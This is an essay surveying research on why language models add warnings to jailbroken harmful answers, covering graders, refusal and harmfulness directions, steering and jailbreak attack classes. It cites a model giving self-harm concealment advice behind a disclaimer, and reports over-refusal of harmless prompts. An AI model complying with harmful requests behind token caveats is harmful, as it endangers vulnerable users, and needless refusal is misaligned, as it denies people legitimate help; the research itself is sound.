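# Safety Caveats in Jailbroken Language Model Outputs: Trained Habit or Recognition of Harm?

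## What a caveated harmful answer is, and what is in dispute

A safety caveat is a warning, disclaimer, moral remark or statement of purpose that a language model attaches to an answer that still gives the user what they asked for. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) ask Gemma-7b-it, a small chat model from Google, how to hide self-harm scars from one's family. The model writes "This advice is not intended to promote self-harm" and then gives the advice.

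The request in this case was plain and involved no trickery. Similar lines also appear in answers to a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

The dispute is over what such a line is evidence of. Gemma's caveat names self-harm, so part of the model may have detected that the topic was dangerous. But "not intended to promote" is also a stock phrase, and a model trained on many examples of it may produce it without recognizing any harm. Or the caveat may owe more to the text around it, since the request already contained the word "self-harm" and a disclaimer helps excuse the advice that follows. A single example can't show which explanation is right, and each may be true of some caveats but not others.

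### Kinds of caveat

By content, caveats fall into five groups, and one answer can carry several:

- statements about being an AI ("As an AI language model");
- legal or moral remarks ("It is illegal to", "it is never acceptable");
- warnings of a hazard to the user, such as burns or poisoning;
- warnings of harm to others, such as the person whom a forged message would cheat;
- statements of purpose, such as "for educational purposes only" or Gemma's line about not promoting self-harm.

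The quoted phrases in the first two groups come from *WildGuard* (2024), which presents a tool for detecting harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. The paper also includes a list of stock phrases for detecting refusals by keyword. One entry is a whole sentence urging the user to treat any code or information "responsibly and within legal and ethical boundaries", even though that sentence only makes sense after the model has provided something.

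It is also a good example of a generic caveat, one that could appear unchanged in answers about quite different harms. A harm-specific caveat names the particular danger, victim or offence involved, as "forging a prescription is a crime" does and "this is illegal" does not. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark of medical answers, uses a related test in which the scorer imagines the answer without its "consult your doctor" phrases and asks whether the rest could still support the user's medical judgment. If it could, the phrases count as disclaimers on a real answer. Otherwise, the model is judged to have dodged the question. *MIRA*
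puts advice to seek urgent care for specific red-flag symptoms in a separate category and does not penalise it, a distinction close to the one between generic and harm-specific caveats.

A caveat can come before, within or after the requested content. A model may also start to comply and then refuse, which is a late refusal. Researchers may classify the same sentence differently depending on what follows it. In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful reasoning traces into 16 kinds. A reasoning trace is the working-out that some models write before a final answer. The sentence "This activity is illegal and could result in prosecution" gets the label Risk Acknowledgement if a refusal follows, and Performative Safety if harmful content follows.

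The Performative Safety label applies to 678 sentences, about two for every three traces, and Risk Acknowledgement applies to 2,919. These labels describe each sentence's role in the trace. They are poor evidence of what happened inside the model when it wrote the sentence, because the definition of Performative Safety already assumes that the model had decided to comply. Claude Sonnet 4.6, another language model, did most of the labelling, guided by 691 human-labelled sentences.

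### How graders count a warned answer

Safety researchers mostly ignore the caveat when they score an answer. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied how a model's remarks about being tested relate to whether it complies. Their rubric counts an answer as compliance if it expresses concern but still gives the requested content, and as a refusal if it gives safety warnings without that content. Human annotators for *WildGuard* followed the same rule, under the name "disclaimer compliance", and the automatic grader that Kirch and colleagues used counts a fulfilled request as a successful jailbreak "even when caveated". By this convention, the Gemma answer counts as compliance.

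Answers that give only part of what the user wanted are harder to classify. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, counts a hedged answer made up of general principles as compliance only when the principles are concrete enough to advance the harmful request. *Jagged Judges* (2026) classifies answers by how severe and actionable the harmful content is. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, coders read the whole response and label it strictly by whether it completes the task. In all three, adding a warning to a useful harmful answer does not make it a refusal.

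Keyword graders instead check for text patterns, which in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) included ethics disclaimers and misuse warnings as well as statements of inability. A response that matched any of them counted as a refusal. On 200 responses, this classifier agreed with the majority vote of three human annotators 80% of the time, and it found more refusals than they did. Some of the extra refusals may well have been caveated answers, which contain wording typical of refusals but still answer the request.

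Counting an answer as a successful jailbreak based on its content is right for measuring danger, because someone who has working instructions can skip the warning. But the resulting success rate doesn't show how many successful answers carried a caveat, what kind of caveat it was, or where it appeared. Evidence about caveats has to come from studies that examine the text itself or what happens inside the model as it writes.

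### Where the words come from

A language model writes by prediction. It takes the text so far, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In symbols, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

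so each token depends on the prompt and on the part of the answer already written.

The position of a caveat is therefore informative. A warning at the start of an answer comes before the model has written any harmful text, so it must be prompted by the request or by some internal preparation for what is coming. A warning at the end can be a response to the harmful text, or can appear only because answers of this sort tend to end with one. A few tokens, such as "Please note:", can also make some kind of caution very likely to follow, whatever led the model to write them.

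The model's token probabilities come from training, and every stage of training can teach caveats. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, much of it from the web. Such text includes medicine leaflets, chemistry forums and hacking tutorials headed "for educational purposes only", so the model learns the caveats along with the subjects they accompany.

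Fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers or preference judgements, then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. A model trained on example answers learns to imitate them, so if the examples attach a caution to every sensitive topic, the model will tend to do the same. Such examples are easy to make in bulk. For *WildGuard*, researchers had GPT-4 answer harmless questions that sound alarming, opening each answer with a caveat and then helping. They wanted these examples because assistants were already answering in this way, and such answers were hard to tell from refusals. They used the data to train a detector, not an assistant. Questions like these commonly provoke over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, often because it contains an alarming word.

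Fine-tuning may not have to teach the phrases. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tests an extra training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, argues that the models probably knew the writing styles from pretraining, so later training may only need to select them. The same could well be true of caveats.

In preference training, people, or a model standing in for them, choose the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the assistant learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters slightly prefer a risky answer with a warning to the same answer without one, the assistant becomes more likely to add a warning, whether or not the raters had a good reason for their preference.

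It is less clear how strongly real reward models push in that direction. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of handling a borderline request, from flat refusal to full compliance. Its 480 participants reacted far less negatively to vague, general information without actionable detail than to a flat refusal, yet the six reward models in the study undervalued such responses. None of the five approaches was a full answer with a warning, so the study doesn't settle the matter. It does show that the scores used in training can differ from what users like, so a phrase may be common mainly because it scores well.

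Current models also differ widely in how often they write disclaimers. *DistressBench* (2026) scores answers to people in crisis, partly on whether they contain expected disclaimers. Muse Spark 1.2 meets most of those criteria, while some other models score near zero on them. Dropping the criteria raises Muse Spark's total score by only 0.002, compared with 0.039 for Qwen3.8 Max. These answers are not jailbroken, but the wide spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable model will add a warning when the subject is serious. Differences in training are the more obvious explanation.

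### Activations, directions and steering

Some of the evidence comes from inside the model. As the model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can treat these lists as points in a high-dimensional space and check whether harmful and harmless prompts fall in different regions. The simplest method is to subtract the average activations over many harmless prompts from the average over many harmful ones, which gives a direction in that space. Activations for harmful and harmless content differ along a harmfulness direction, and activations for refusing and complying differ along a refusal direction. There is evidence that models encode the two directions separately.

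Researchers can also find a direction by training a probe, a small classifier that reads activations. The linear probe of Kirch and colleagues computes

ŷ = sigmoid(w · x + w₀)

where x is the activation at the last token of the prompt, w is the direction the probe has learned, w₀ is a constant, and ŷ is the estimated probability that a jailbreak will succeed. Their probes were right more than 80% of the time on three of five models and at least 70% on the other two, but they often did worse than guessing on types of attack absent from their training data.

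A good probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding a direction w to the activations, or removing it, and seeing how the output changes. In the linear case, each activation h becomes h + αw, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. Kirch and colleagues used a non-linear variant to push Gemma's activations away from the pattern of a successful jailbreak, and the model refused the question about scars and urged professional help. So internal features affect whether Gemma complies. But the experiment doesn't show where the caveat comes from, because the whole answer changed and not just the warning.

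The effects of steering can also be less specific than they look. Zhuang and Aranguri cite earlier work in which unrelated vectors did as well as vectors built to suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Researchers would therefore need to compare the results with those from unrelated vectors before attributing a change in caveats to harm in particular.

### What "recognizes the harm" can mean

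People who say that a caveat shows the model "recognizes the harm" may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim, which concerns only behaviour, is that caveats become more frequent or change in content as the material gets more dangerous. Experimenters can test this without looking inside the model by varying the harm and holding the rest of the request fixed. The result is only interesting if they also control for alarming words, since a filter that looks for the word "poison" would pass a crude version of the test.

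A stronger, causal claim is that the model has an internal state that distinguishes harmful from harmless content, and that this state causes the caveat. Outputs alone can't establish this. An obvious test would be to strengthen or weaken a harmfulness direction in the model's activations, keep the prompt fixed, and see whether caveats become more or less frequent. Finding a harm signal that drives refusals wouldn't be enough, since caveats might depend on something else. The term "harm recognition" belongs with this causal claim when it means an internal state that affects what the model writes.

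The strongest claim is that the model judges the act wrong. A harm signal could track what people tend to forbid, or what sort of text tends to come before a refusal, without being a moral judgement. To call it one, we would want the model to apply the same standard to unfamiliar cases, distinguish wrong acts from merely risky or illegal ones, and give reasons that bear on its conclusions. The sentence "this is unethical" is weak evidence of judgement because models learn to produce such sentences in training.

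None of these claims implies that the model cares whether harm occurs. A customs officer can identify contraband accurately, and even believe smuggling is wrong, without caring whether any gets through.

### What each view predicts

On the habit view, a model learns caveats as phrases from text full of them, and the topic or format of an answer triggers them. Supporters can cite evidence that alignment training changes mostly stylistic tokens. On the recognition view, an internal harm signal causes the caveat, whether or not the model makes a moral judgement.

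On the echo-or-justification view, the phrase "for educational purposes" repeats a purpose that the user supplied, or helps make a harmful answer look acceptable. Kakkar and colleagues distinguish Performative Safety, where the text still treats the content as harmful and adds a cautionary label, from Constraint Reframing, where the text recasts the request as educational, fictional or theoretical and therefore not harmful. The phrase can fit either label.

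These views overlap. Even a phrase learned by rote may need an internal harm signal to trigger it, so the dispute is more about what triggers the caveat than where its wording came from. Habit can also produce specific wording. A model trained on thousands of warnings about mixing cleaning products may name the toxic fumes out of habit. Specific wording is therefore weaker evidence of recognition than it first appears, unless the harm is unusual or the request disguises it. The predictions below are for the plain form of each view.

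| View | Wording | Timing | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Generic formulas that recur across unrelated harms | Customary places, such as the opening or the close, however harmful the text so far | Sensitive topics, alarming words and familiar answer formats, including in harmless requests |
| Recognition | Names the particular danger, victim or offence, even where the request does not | More likely once the harm becomes clear, including partway through an answer | Harmful meaning, even in innocent wording; changes when researchers steer a harmfulness direction |
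| Echo or justification | Repeats the user's stated purpose or framing, or presents the content as acceptable | Before or beside the content it excuses | A purpose or framing in the request (echo), or a harmful answer in need of an excuse (justification) |

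## The case that caveats are a trained verbal habit

The habit view starts from the fact that developers have deliberately trained models to write caveats. Its supporters can also point out that some disclaimers have nearly vanished from newer models' answers, although the questions are as risky as before. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary answers and refusals, so it bears only indirectly on jailbroken answers.

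### How Meta trained caveats into Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper introducing its open models of that name, describes the guidelines Meta gave annotators for writing training answers to risky prompts. A good answer was supposed to address any immediate safety concern first, then explain the potential risks to the user, and finally give additional information if possible. An annotator who follows these guidelines will often write a warning and then some help, whether the topic is theft, defamation or financial advice.

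Annotators wrote prompts that might provoke an unsafe answer, along with the safe answer the model should give instead. After a few thousand of these examples, the model was already addressing safety concerns and explaining why a topic might be sensitive, often in more detail than the average annotator. Meta then switched entirely to preference training, in which annotators chose the safest of several answers and Meta trained a safety reward model on their choices.

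Meta also used a technique called context distillation, which shows how a tone of concern can come from a few added words. The researchers put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt and collected the answer. They then fine-tuned the model to give that answer without the extra sentence. If s is the added text and x the prompt, the model first produces an answer y from

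p(y | s, x)

and training then raises p(y | x), the probability of the same answer to the bare prompt. For some prompts, s was a template for answering that category of risk.

The paper gives two responses to a request to write a silly guide claiming that the moon landing was faked. With a general text about being a good assistant, the model refuses and calls such a guide harmful and disrespectful to the people involved in the landing. With the template for misinformation, it refuses by citing its "programming rules" and recommends fact-checking. The request is the same in both cases, so the added text probably explains the different reasons.

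Context distillation could make an already good answer less relevant, because the model resorted too often to what the paper calls "generic concerns". Meta therefore kept a distilled answer only if the safety reward model scored it above the original. Even so, the paper warns that users of the finished model may get "too many safety details". At least some of Llama 2's generic caveats were therefore a known by-product of training.

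Leaving a caveat out could also count against the model. In Meta's human evaluation, Llama 2 had relatively more safety violations in the unqualified advice category, partly because its responses sometimes lacked a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". This evaluation was not part of the model's training, but annotators who also expected disclaimers could have passed that preference on through the reward model.

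Safety training could also make a model refuse harmless prompts. Meta varied the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples and found that false refusals became more common as the amount grew. They remained rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were much more frequent on 210 borderline prompts that only sounded dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack". The model sometimes had trouble with prompts containing words like "bomb" that often occur in unsafe text. A model could presumably add caveats to harmless text in the same way.

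Developers still use the basic recipe. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes safety fine-tuning, which pairs unsafe prompts with refusals or safe answers, as a common defence. It credits the method with blocking over 95% of unsafe prompts on some benchmarks, but also shows a small Llama 3.2 model refusing a harmless request.

More than 350 people tried to provoke unsafe answers from Meta's model during its development. Meta reports that early versions tended to give unsafe content without comment. Slightly later versions called the content inappropriate to discuss, then continued with "With that said" and provided it. The latest versions, according to Meta, no longer did this. So the caveated harmful answer was a stage between plain compliance and refusal.

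On the habit view, the model learned to write the disapproving sentence before it learned to withhold the content. Meta's own description, that these models "display knowledge that the content is problematic", is closer to the recognition view. The observation fits both views, because training may have taught the model to add a sentence on certain topics, or it may have strengthened a harm signal enough to change the opening of the answer but not the rest.

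### Which words fine-tuning changes

Meta's account shows that training can produce caveats, but not how much else the same training changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured this by comparing fine-tuned models, which they call aligned, with base models, which have had only pretraining. Their method works through an answer one token at a time:

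1. Give the aligned model a question q and record its answer o₁, o₂, o₃ and so on, always taking the most probable token.
2. At each position t, give the base model the question and the aligned model's answer so far, that is, q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁.
3. Rank every possible next token by the probability that the base model assigns to it, and find the rank η of oₜ, the token that the aligned model chose.
4. Class the position as unshifted if η = 1, marginal if η is 2 or 3, and shifted if η is greater than 3.

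At an unshifted position, the base model would have written the same token as the fine-tuned model. A token at a shifted position is there because of fine-tuning, since the base model would have been unlikely to write it.

Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 prompts. Between Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. The share of shifted tokens was similarly small when they compared Llama-2-7b with Vicuna-7b, and Mistral-7b with Mistral-Instruct. Vicuna-7b and Mistral-Instruct were fine-tuned on example answers, without preference training.

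The words that carried the facts were mostly at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were largely stylistic and included safety disclaimers. Examples are "However", "cannot", "sorry", the "must point" of "I must point out", and the first piece of "Remember", which typically introduces a closing reminder.

Supporters of the habit view see safety disclaimers as similar to greetings and compliments. A model that opens with "Great question" hasn't judged the question to be great, and they can fairly ask why "Remember, this is illegal" should be different.

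The two models also become more alike as the answer goes on. After about five tokens, the aligned model's choice was on average among the base model's top five. This suggests that for warnings at the end of an answer, fine-tuning may make the word "Remember" likely, while the base model can already complete the sentence.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without fine-tuning. They gave base models a prompt of about 670 words, containing general instructions and three sample exchanges in the style of a polite assistant. In one exchange, the assistant declined to help hurt a friend and ended by reminding the user that violence has serious consequences. ChatGPT scored the safety of the answers to 200 harmful or provocative prompts from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7b scored 1.57 with a bare question-and-answer format and 4.29 with the new prompt. Eight sample exchanges raised its score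 to 4.97, against 5.00 for the fine-tuned chat model. With plainly styled examples and no general instructions, it scored only 1.97.

So a page of text can bring out most of the safe manner that Meta's training produced, at least as ChatGPT scored it. The ranks don't show that the base model would have written nearly the same answers by itself. They were computed with the aligned model's text as context, and a few different words near the start of an answer can change everything after them. The models were also small ones from 2023.

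*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) extended the analysis to larger and more varied models: Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b. It found that base models are least certain at the positions that fine-tuning shifts. Positions where the base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 made up only 11% of the text but accounted for over 80% of the shifted positions.

Fei and colleagues used this to build a two-model writing method. A large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, then a much smaller aligned model supplies one word before the base model continues. The small model contributes about 10% of the tokens, mostly formatting and transition words. On open-ended requests, the combined answers were about as good as those of the large aligned model and much safer than those of the base model alone. If a model a seventh or a fourteenth of the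 size can make answers safer one word at a time, writing in a safe manner may not require much understanding of the particular danger.

When Fei and colleagues gave the three-example prompt from Lin and colleagues to OLMo-7b, the model treated harmless questions as unsafe and refused them. It scored zero on a set of puzzles about whether a coin ends up heads or tails. Since these puzzles are harmless, the model was apparently copying the cautious manner without being able to tell when caution was needed.

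It is uncertain how far this carries over to current models. Fei and colleagues note that developers now often use the later stages of training to improve skills such as mathematical reasoning and coding, and they leave open how well their method would work with such models. The shares of shifted tokens in Llama 2 and Mistral are best treated as measurements of older models. The finding more likely to last is that fine-tuning can change how cautious a model sounds by changing a small part of its text.

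### The decline of medical disclaimers

If caveats are a habit, developers should be able to remove them without removing the model's knowledge of the subject. Medical answers offer a rough test, because researchers can ask older and newer models the same questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 language models. They also showed 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images to 14 models that can interpret images.

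The questions came from common patient searches, with 100 in each of five areas: symptoms and treatment, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results. Each image came with a simple question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" The researchers submitted every question and image three times to each model between February and April 2025, so the years in their results are the models' release years.

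The researchers counted a statement as a disclaimer only if it made clear that the model was not a licensed medical professional and that its answer was no substitute for professional advice. Advice to see a doctor didn't count. They searched for typical phrases and checked the results by hand. They were therefore measuring a very generic caveat.

Among language models, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The trend is less smooth than it looks, because the 2022 figure covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2024 average depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave them in 2.5%. By 2025, rates were low across models: GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them in 1.8% of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2.1%.

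Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers on images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure doesn't fit their own results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. A simple average over the four 2025 models is about 10%, while the same calculation for 2023 gives about 20%, close to the published figure. Disclaimers on images seem to have fallen by about half, and to have almost disappeared from the newest models of three of the four developers.

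The best evidence for the habit view is the change within a single model line. On the same mammograms, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gave disclaimers 11.7% of the time, the August version 1.7% and the November version never. A change in training or in the developer's policy is a much more likely explanation than GPT-4o losing the ability to recognize a mammogram as a serious medical matter in six months. But Sharma and colleagues could not establish the cause, because companies don't publish how they control disclaimers.

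The variation in disclaimers across topics also looks more like each model's learned style than a measure of danger. GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers on mental health, 13.7% on emergencies and 0.3% on medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can be deadly. It added them to 9.6% of its answers about test results, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for 99% of the same questions. Danger does affect some kinds of medical caution, since *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found that highly urgent questions almost always drew explicit or urgent referrals.

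Sharma and colleagues also found that, among the image models, those with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers (r = −0.64). Perhaps the disclaimers partly reflected doubt about the answer and became rarer as the models improved. If so, they would carry some information about reliability, though not about harm. But later models tend to be more accurate, and developers may have removed disclaimers over the same period for unrelated reasons, so the correlation can't show whether the disclaimers reflected doubt.

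Disclaimers have not disappeared everywhere. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a study of hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its responses, Gemini in 76.8% and Claude in 60.0%. The study's definition of a disclaimer was similar to that of Sharma and colleagues, so the difference between their results probably comes from the images, the questions or the model versions.

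The form of the prompt can greatly affect how often a model adds caveats. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, which dealt with Kawasaki disease, counted both explicit disclaimers and reminders to see a professional. GPT-4o included one in 1.3% of its answers under one style of prompt and in roughly 70% under another. The disease was the same, so its danger can't explain the gap, but a habit triggered by the format could. Another possible explanation is that a prompt suggested the user was a doctor or already knew the risks, in which case leaving out the reminder would be sensible.

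### Set phrases in refusals and disclaimers

Refusals also support the habit view, because their wording has changed while models have continued to refuse. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested each of 16 models on 200 harmful requests. The older models often refused with a near-fixed template and gave no reason. Such responses made up 92% of refusals from GPT-4o, 77% from Llama 3.1 8B and 68% from Llama 3.1 70B. Most of the other models usually gave an ethical reason. The paper suggests that the older pattern may be a sign of cruder safety training.

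Apologies have changed even more. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. The apology evidently wasn't needed for the refusal. It looks like a phrase that one generation of training encouraged and later ones did not.

If this wording came from a model's understanding of the request, we might expect larger models, or models that reason before answering, to word their refusals in noticeably different ways. The two sizes of Llama 3.1 differed by only 2.4 percentage points on average across the stylistic features in the study, and turning reasoning on or off made an average difference of 2.0 points. Size mattered more for Qwen3, where the smaller model apologized in 14% of refusals and the larger in 61%. The effects had no consistent direction, and the researchers suspect they come from how particular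 models were trained.

Disclaimers are also common in models with weak safety training. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) found them in 60.29% of outputs from Grok 3, 53% from Qwen3 30B and 45.39% from DeepSeek-V3, counting whole conversations and not only the harmful answers. Training evidently instils disclaimers much more easily than reliable refusals.

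Some of these formulas may come from pretraining. *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models* (Vinay, Spitale and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added warnings to false health posts in no "decipherable pattern". The models sometimes put a similar disclaimer inside the post, in the voice of its imaginary author. There, a reminder to consult a professional is part of the imitation, so the model can produce the words of a warning simply because posts of that kind contain them.

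### Why a learned phrase can still depend on harm

The main reply to these arguments is that a model can use a phrase selectively even if it learned the phrase by rote. A pharmacist who learned to say "do not take this with alcohol" in her training still says it only about certain drugs. In a model, a harm signal could similarly determine when a caveat appears.

Training a verbal habit could itself connect a representation of harm to a stock phrase. Llama 2's training shows how this might happen. It paired cautious answers with prompts about crime, hatred, self-harm and bad professional advice. Fine-tuning strengthens whatever features of the model help it predict where caution belongs. Alarming words and the general topic would both help, but the categories don't share much vocabulary. If pretraining had already given the model some representation of harmfulness, that would be a single cue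 for all of them.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-70b general instructions and only one sample exchange, which was about renewable energy. Its safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.88. The instructions included a rule against harmful or illegal content, but the prompt contained no example of a refusal, so the model had to infer which requests the rule covered. It had apparently learned enough in pretraining to do so. The score measures the safety of answers in general, and the result doesn't show that the same knowledge triggers caveats in unsafe answers.

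The token-shift method also can't distinguish a trained habit from recognition of harm. A shifted "However" shows that fine-tuning made the word more likely at that point, but the shift would look the same whether a harm signal, the word "bomb" or the usual structure of an answer caused it.

The argument from the decline in disclaimers has a similar gap, because a developer can train a model to stop writing a sentence without changing its ability to detect what used to prompt it. The absence of disclaimers in GPT-4o's answers about mammograms in November 2024 doesn't show that it had stopped recognizing them as serious, or that its disclaimers in May had been automatic. Apologies are a clearer example. Newer models have stopped apologizing but still refuse most harmful requests, so they must still be responding to something in those requests.

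The medical disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues counted also differ in subject from warnings about harm, because they are about the model's qualifications. A company might drop "I am not a doctor" because users find it tiresome or because the answers have improved. Neither reason would apply in the same way to a warning that a forged message could cost its victim their savings.

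## The case that caveats express recognition of harm

The recognition view is consistent with training having supplied the wording of a caveat, as long as a harm signal triggers the caveat. The strongest version of the view is that registering harm and refusing are separate processes inside a safety-trained model. A jailbreak would then block the refusal but leave the harm signal in place, and the signal would produce a warning or moral remark beside the content.

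*Mood Matters* (2026), which studies how the grammatical form of a request affects refusal, includes an answer with such a caveat. The model gives tips for manipulating slot machines and adds that they are "often considered unethical". On the recognition view, the model recognized what was wrong with the request, and its only failure was not refusing it.

This would also explain the intermediate versions of Llama 2, which called content inappropriate and then supplied it. Some researchers working on jailbreak defences also treat disclaimers as a sign of latent awareness of harm.

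There is good evidence that models have a harm signal separate from refusal. Whether that signal persists during a jailbreak depends on the attack, and the claim that it causes the caveats is still mostly inference.

### How to find a harm signal

Researchers call the difference between two average activations a difference-of-means direction. If D⁺ is a set of harmful texts, D⁻ is a set of harmless ones, and h(x) is the activation that text x produces at a given layer and position, the direction is

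v = (1/|D⁺|) Σ h(x) − (1/|D⁻|) Σ h(x)

where the first sum runs over the harmful texts, the second runs over the harmless texts, and |D| is the number of texts in a set. Researchers often divide v by its own length, so that only its direction matters.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the average activation is (5, 2) for harmful texts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, then v is (4, 0). The second number in v is 0 because the two averages match there, however much that number varies from text to text.

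To score a new text, researchers measure how closely its activation h lines up with v, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

This is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

The calculation captures any average difference between the two sets of texts, which could be topic, tone or length as well as harmfulness. Calling the result a "harmfulness direction" is justified only if the researchers chose well-matched texts or tested the direction in other ways.

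### Harmfulness and refusal in the prompt

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. Chat software adds special markers after a user's request to show that the assistant's turn comes next. The researchers read activations at the last token of the request and at the last of these markers. Both positions can carry information about the whole request, but refusal depended on the markers. Llama 3 refused 96% of harmful requests with them and 58.9% without them.

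Ordinary prompts make it hard to tell harmfulness from refusal, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. One of the latter asked how to "strangle options", which is a question about investing. For each exception, they calculated

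s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)

where μ_harmful is the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused, and μ_harmless is the average for harmless requests that it accepted. A positive s means that the request looks more like the harmful ones.

At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly grouped with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused mostly grouped with other harmless ones. At the last marker, these exceptions grouped instead by whether the model refused.

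The harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with words such as "kill". Those words had apparently led the models to refuse, yet the activations at the end of these requests were still grouped with those of harmless ones. This partly answers the objection that a harm signal is only a reaction to alarming words. The researchers had also included other XSTest questions in the harmless average, which would have helped keep alarming words from counting as harm.

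They then built a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from activations at the last marker. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests could make a model refuse them. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals for up to 94% of these requests and the refusal direction for up to 100%. The harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect in Llama 2 and Qwen2, perhaps because a harm signal is not always enough to produce a refusal.

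Since both directions can cause refusals, this experiment doesn't show that they do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it require opposite answers. After each request, they asked whether it could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". "Certainly" sounds like the start of a compliant answer, but here it means the request is harmful.

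For harmless requests, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction shifted their answers towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them unchanged. For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction led the models to answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

The harmfulness direction therefore affects what a model writes about harm, not only whether it refuses. This matters for caveats because "this is illegal" is also a judgement about a request, and a model can write it without refusing. But the experiment asked the models for a judgement, whereas models add most caveats without being asked. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the refusal direction had almost no effect when the researchers added it to the request alone, so they added it to the closing markers as well.

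Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories. The corresponding figure for refusal directions was 0.89. Subtracting the hate direction from requests in that category could make the model answer "No" to the question about harm every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32% of the same requests.

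A signal that differs between kinds of harm could help a model write a harm-specific caveat, but it could also largely reflect topic. A company might prohibit political campaigning without thinking that it injures anyone, so "harmfulness" in these experiments may partly mean "the sort of thing that assistants aren't supposed to help with".

### Whether the signal survives a jailbreak

If caveats express recognition of harm, the harm signal must remain when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues tested this with three classes of attack. Adversarial suffixes add a machine-optimized string to the request, persuasion rewrites the request as a reasoned appeal, and prompting templates place it inside a prepared scenario. For each successful jailbreak, the researchers averaged s over the model's layers and counted the prompt as harmful if the average was positive. The table gives the share of successful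 jailbreaks they counted as harmful.

| Attack class | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Prompting templates | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |

When prompts used suffixes, the models complied even though the harm signal was nearly always present, as the recognition view requires. But in Llama 2, more than half of the successful persuasive prompts looked harmless by this measure. If an answer to one of those harmless-looking prompts opens with a warning, this harm signal is unlikely to be the reason.

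The measure also works less well on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a set of messages from real users, it identified 34.0% of unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 31.7% with Llama 3. With Llama 2 it identified 72.7%, but it also flagged nearly two-thirds of the safe messages. On a separate content moderation test, adding a few examples of sexual content raised Qwen2's detection of that category from 21.5% to 94.1%. The activations evidently contained the information, but the original averages did not capture it.

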